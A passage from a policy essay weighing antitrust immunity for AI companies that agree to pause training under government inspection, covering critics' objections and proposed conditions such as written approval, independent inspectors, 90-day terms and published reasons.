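A federal law would be hard to enact, whether it offered AI companies immunity in exchange for access or simply required access. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has said that AI regulation will be a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. The exchange has better prospects in a state such as California, where the governor and legislature already want more oversight.

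### Why do opponents distrust the offer?

In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, the combination that trading immunity for oversight depends on. He was giving a personal opinion and noted that the President would set AI policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

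The suspicion is well founded, because each request makes the other more dangerous. Regulation can keep new competitors out of a market, and an antitrust exemption can then let the existing companies stop competing with one another. The administration expressed the same fear in its charge of "moat-digging", which Law360 reported.

A pause among the leading companies, however, would give everyone else time to catch up. It would protect the leaders from competition only if the rules also held back companies that had not signed. Congress could prevent that by applying the duties that come with immunity only to companies that ask for it, so that newcomers would face no added burden. But even without shutting out rivals, the leaders could still profit by sparing themselves an expensive race. An inspector who knew each company's training plans would be more likely than a judge to recognise a pause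 meant to save money, but might still miss it.

Two Republican senators spoke out against an exemption on the same day as Ferguson (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). Banks is also a Republican, so the party is divided on the question.

Legislators could object that immunity takes a right to sue away from millions of constituents who have no say in the agreement. Officials could partly answer this by hearing from customers before approving a pause, but they could not make up for the lost claims. Congress could instead let customers recover their actual losses but not three times that amount, as it does for registered research ventures. Fewer companies would then agree to inspections, because they would get less in return.

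#### Could the companies simply talk within the law?

Hanley and Rao, who call the request for an exemption a ruse, propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". If developers can hold useful talks now, Congress has no reason to permanently give up antitrust enforcement to enable them. A future government that is willing to regulate can make the larger decisions about pace, and it will be in a stronger position if the companies do not already have immunity.

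This argument is convincing for talks between companies, since antitrust law already leaves room for them to share information about threats and design tests together. But a better structure for talks would not shield companies from antitrust liability if they agreed to stop training.

Waiting also has a downside. If "real leadership" means a new president, it cannot arrive before January 2029. Felstead notes METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete by themselves doubles roughly every four months. If that trend continued, the tasks would become 64 times longer in two years. A temporary immunity that expired in 2029 would leave the next government free to choose something else.

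The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp suggests another route in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), published in the newsletter The Monopoly Problem. He prefers a properly constructed standard-setting body, possibly with government members, to a bare agreement among competitors to restrain innovation. He thinks such an agreement is unlikely to work because the competitors will choose the amount of progress that earns them the most profit, which is almost certainly less than the best amount. About 600 private standard-setting bodies operate in the United States, and antitrust law has long tolerated them.

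Members of a body of this kind can agree not to use or sell a product that the body has identified as unsafe, and insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet its standards. Courts give such bodies considerable freedom. In *Eliason*, a case about standards for commercial refrigerators, a court said that a challenger had to show either discrimination against its product or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

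Hovenkamp's proposal would probably work for most safety standards without immunity, but it is less suited to a pause in training. An engineer can inspect a refrigerator before anyone sells it, but some of the dangers that worry developers arise during training, before there is a product to certify. A standard requiring all members to stop training would also look much more like the bare agreement he rejects. He accepts that a powerful enough threat might change how courts treat such an agreement, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that in advance.

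#### What did the antitrust experts prefer?

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the rollout of AI for safety reasons should have special protection. In *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), the Chamber reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption for every case. A third wanted the government to regulate AI before harm occurs and thought no exemption was necessary.

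The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists distrust exemptions, although the Chamber chose the experts and published selected answers rather than a count. It is weaker evidence about supervised immunity, because the Chamber asked the experts to choose between existing law and "an exemption or guidance". It did not ask about an exemption that would depend on an official's approval and on access to the companies.

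The experts' preferred remedy would also leave subscribers free to sue. This matters a great deal for a pause but hardly at all for threat sharing or joint testing, which give subscribers little to sue about. At least one respondent thought explicit coordination did call for an exemption or guidance.

One expert objected that antitrust agencies lack both the authority and the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and cited the engineers' case. If that is right, Congress should not leave the decision on a pause to antitrust lawyers alone. A technical regulator could judge the danger, while the Justice Department checked whether a less restrictive agreement would be enough.

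### What conditions would a bargain need?

Conditions on immunity cannot force a company to join, but they can address many of the objections to protecting companies that do. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism for pauses, rejects any general exemption from antitrust law, and wants conditions that stop companies from using safety agreements as cover for ordinary collusion.

#### Named conduct

Each approval should list the companies, the training runs that will stop and the test result that triggers the pause. Companies could still be sued over anything not on the list. This addresses the complaint that they want a broad exemption, and it gives inspectors something definite to check. However, developers could draft the list in their own favor, for example by leaving out smaller runs.

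#### A written decision in advance

The companies should have no protection until an official has approved the agreement in writing. The Schiff–Banks bill lacks this step. Amodei wants the government to follow "a well-defined administrative process" when it blocks models, without arbitrary or secretive judgements. It should follow the same kind of process when deciding whether to approve a joint pause.

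A written decision is not necessarily independent. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct oversight of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. An administration could use similar control to approve a pause that helped its friends or refuse one it disliked. Requiring separate findings from the technical regulator and the Justice Department would make this harder, but the President appoints the heads of both.

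#### Independent technical staff

This is probably the hardest condition to meet. Cohen told Newsweek that society needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own. Karpf explains that such expertise is scarce because someone who does the same work as Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and someone whom the company's backers pay equally well is hardly independent.

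Congress could charge the companies a fee, let the regulator use it to pay salaries close to the industry's, and bar inspectors for two years from joining any company they had inspected. An inspector's income would then depend less on a company's approval. But the ban would also discourage good applicants, and many of those who still applied would have friends and former colleagues in the companies, which an agency could not completely avoid in such a small field.

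The antitrust agencies also have staffing problems. A former chief of the Antitrust Division said that applicants no longer needed the substantial record the division used to require, and presented this as good news for young lawyers, according to Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*. An inexperienced lawyer facing five companies' legal teams may find it easiest to approve what the companies propose.

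#### A short term

An approval should expire after perhaps 90 days unless officials make a new decision based on new evidence. This limits the damage if the first decision was wrong and partly answers Hovenkamp's point that competitors will choose too little progress if they can. It also gives companies less time to wear down their supervisor, as some hospitals did.

Developers could still ask for one renewal after another, so a short term is a poor fit for Amodei's fifth principle, a continuing limit on how fast the whole industry advances. If the public wants such a limit, Congress should set it by law for every developer, instead of leaving an official to renew a private agreement every few months for years.

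#### Published reasons

The official should publish the reasons for each decision, except for details that would endanger security. Suppose a pause begins because a model can help design a pathogen. The public could learn which companies had stopped, for how long, and why the official thought a shorter pause would not be enough, without learning how anyone had tested the model. Voters and legislators who dislike losing the right to sue would at least know who was responsible for the decision.

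Critics who suspect a ruse would still have to take the secret evidence on trust, unless a congressional committee with its own technical advisers could examine it in private.

#### No exchange of prices or commercial plans

The companies should send commercially sensitive information to the official and never to one another. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is a partial model. It does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution unless a venture reasonably requires them. A statute on pauses could drop that exception, since all such information would go through the official. This would address much of the experts' concern about collusion in the name of safety.

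The ban would not prevent every loss of competition during a pause. A developer that knows from the agreement that its main rivals cannot train a better model for 90 days has less reason to cut its prices, even if nobody has mentioned prices.
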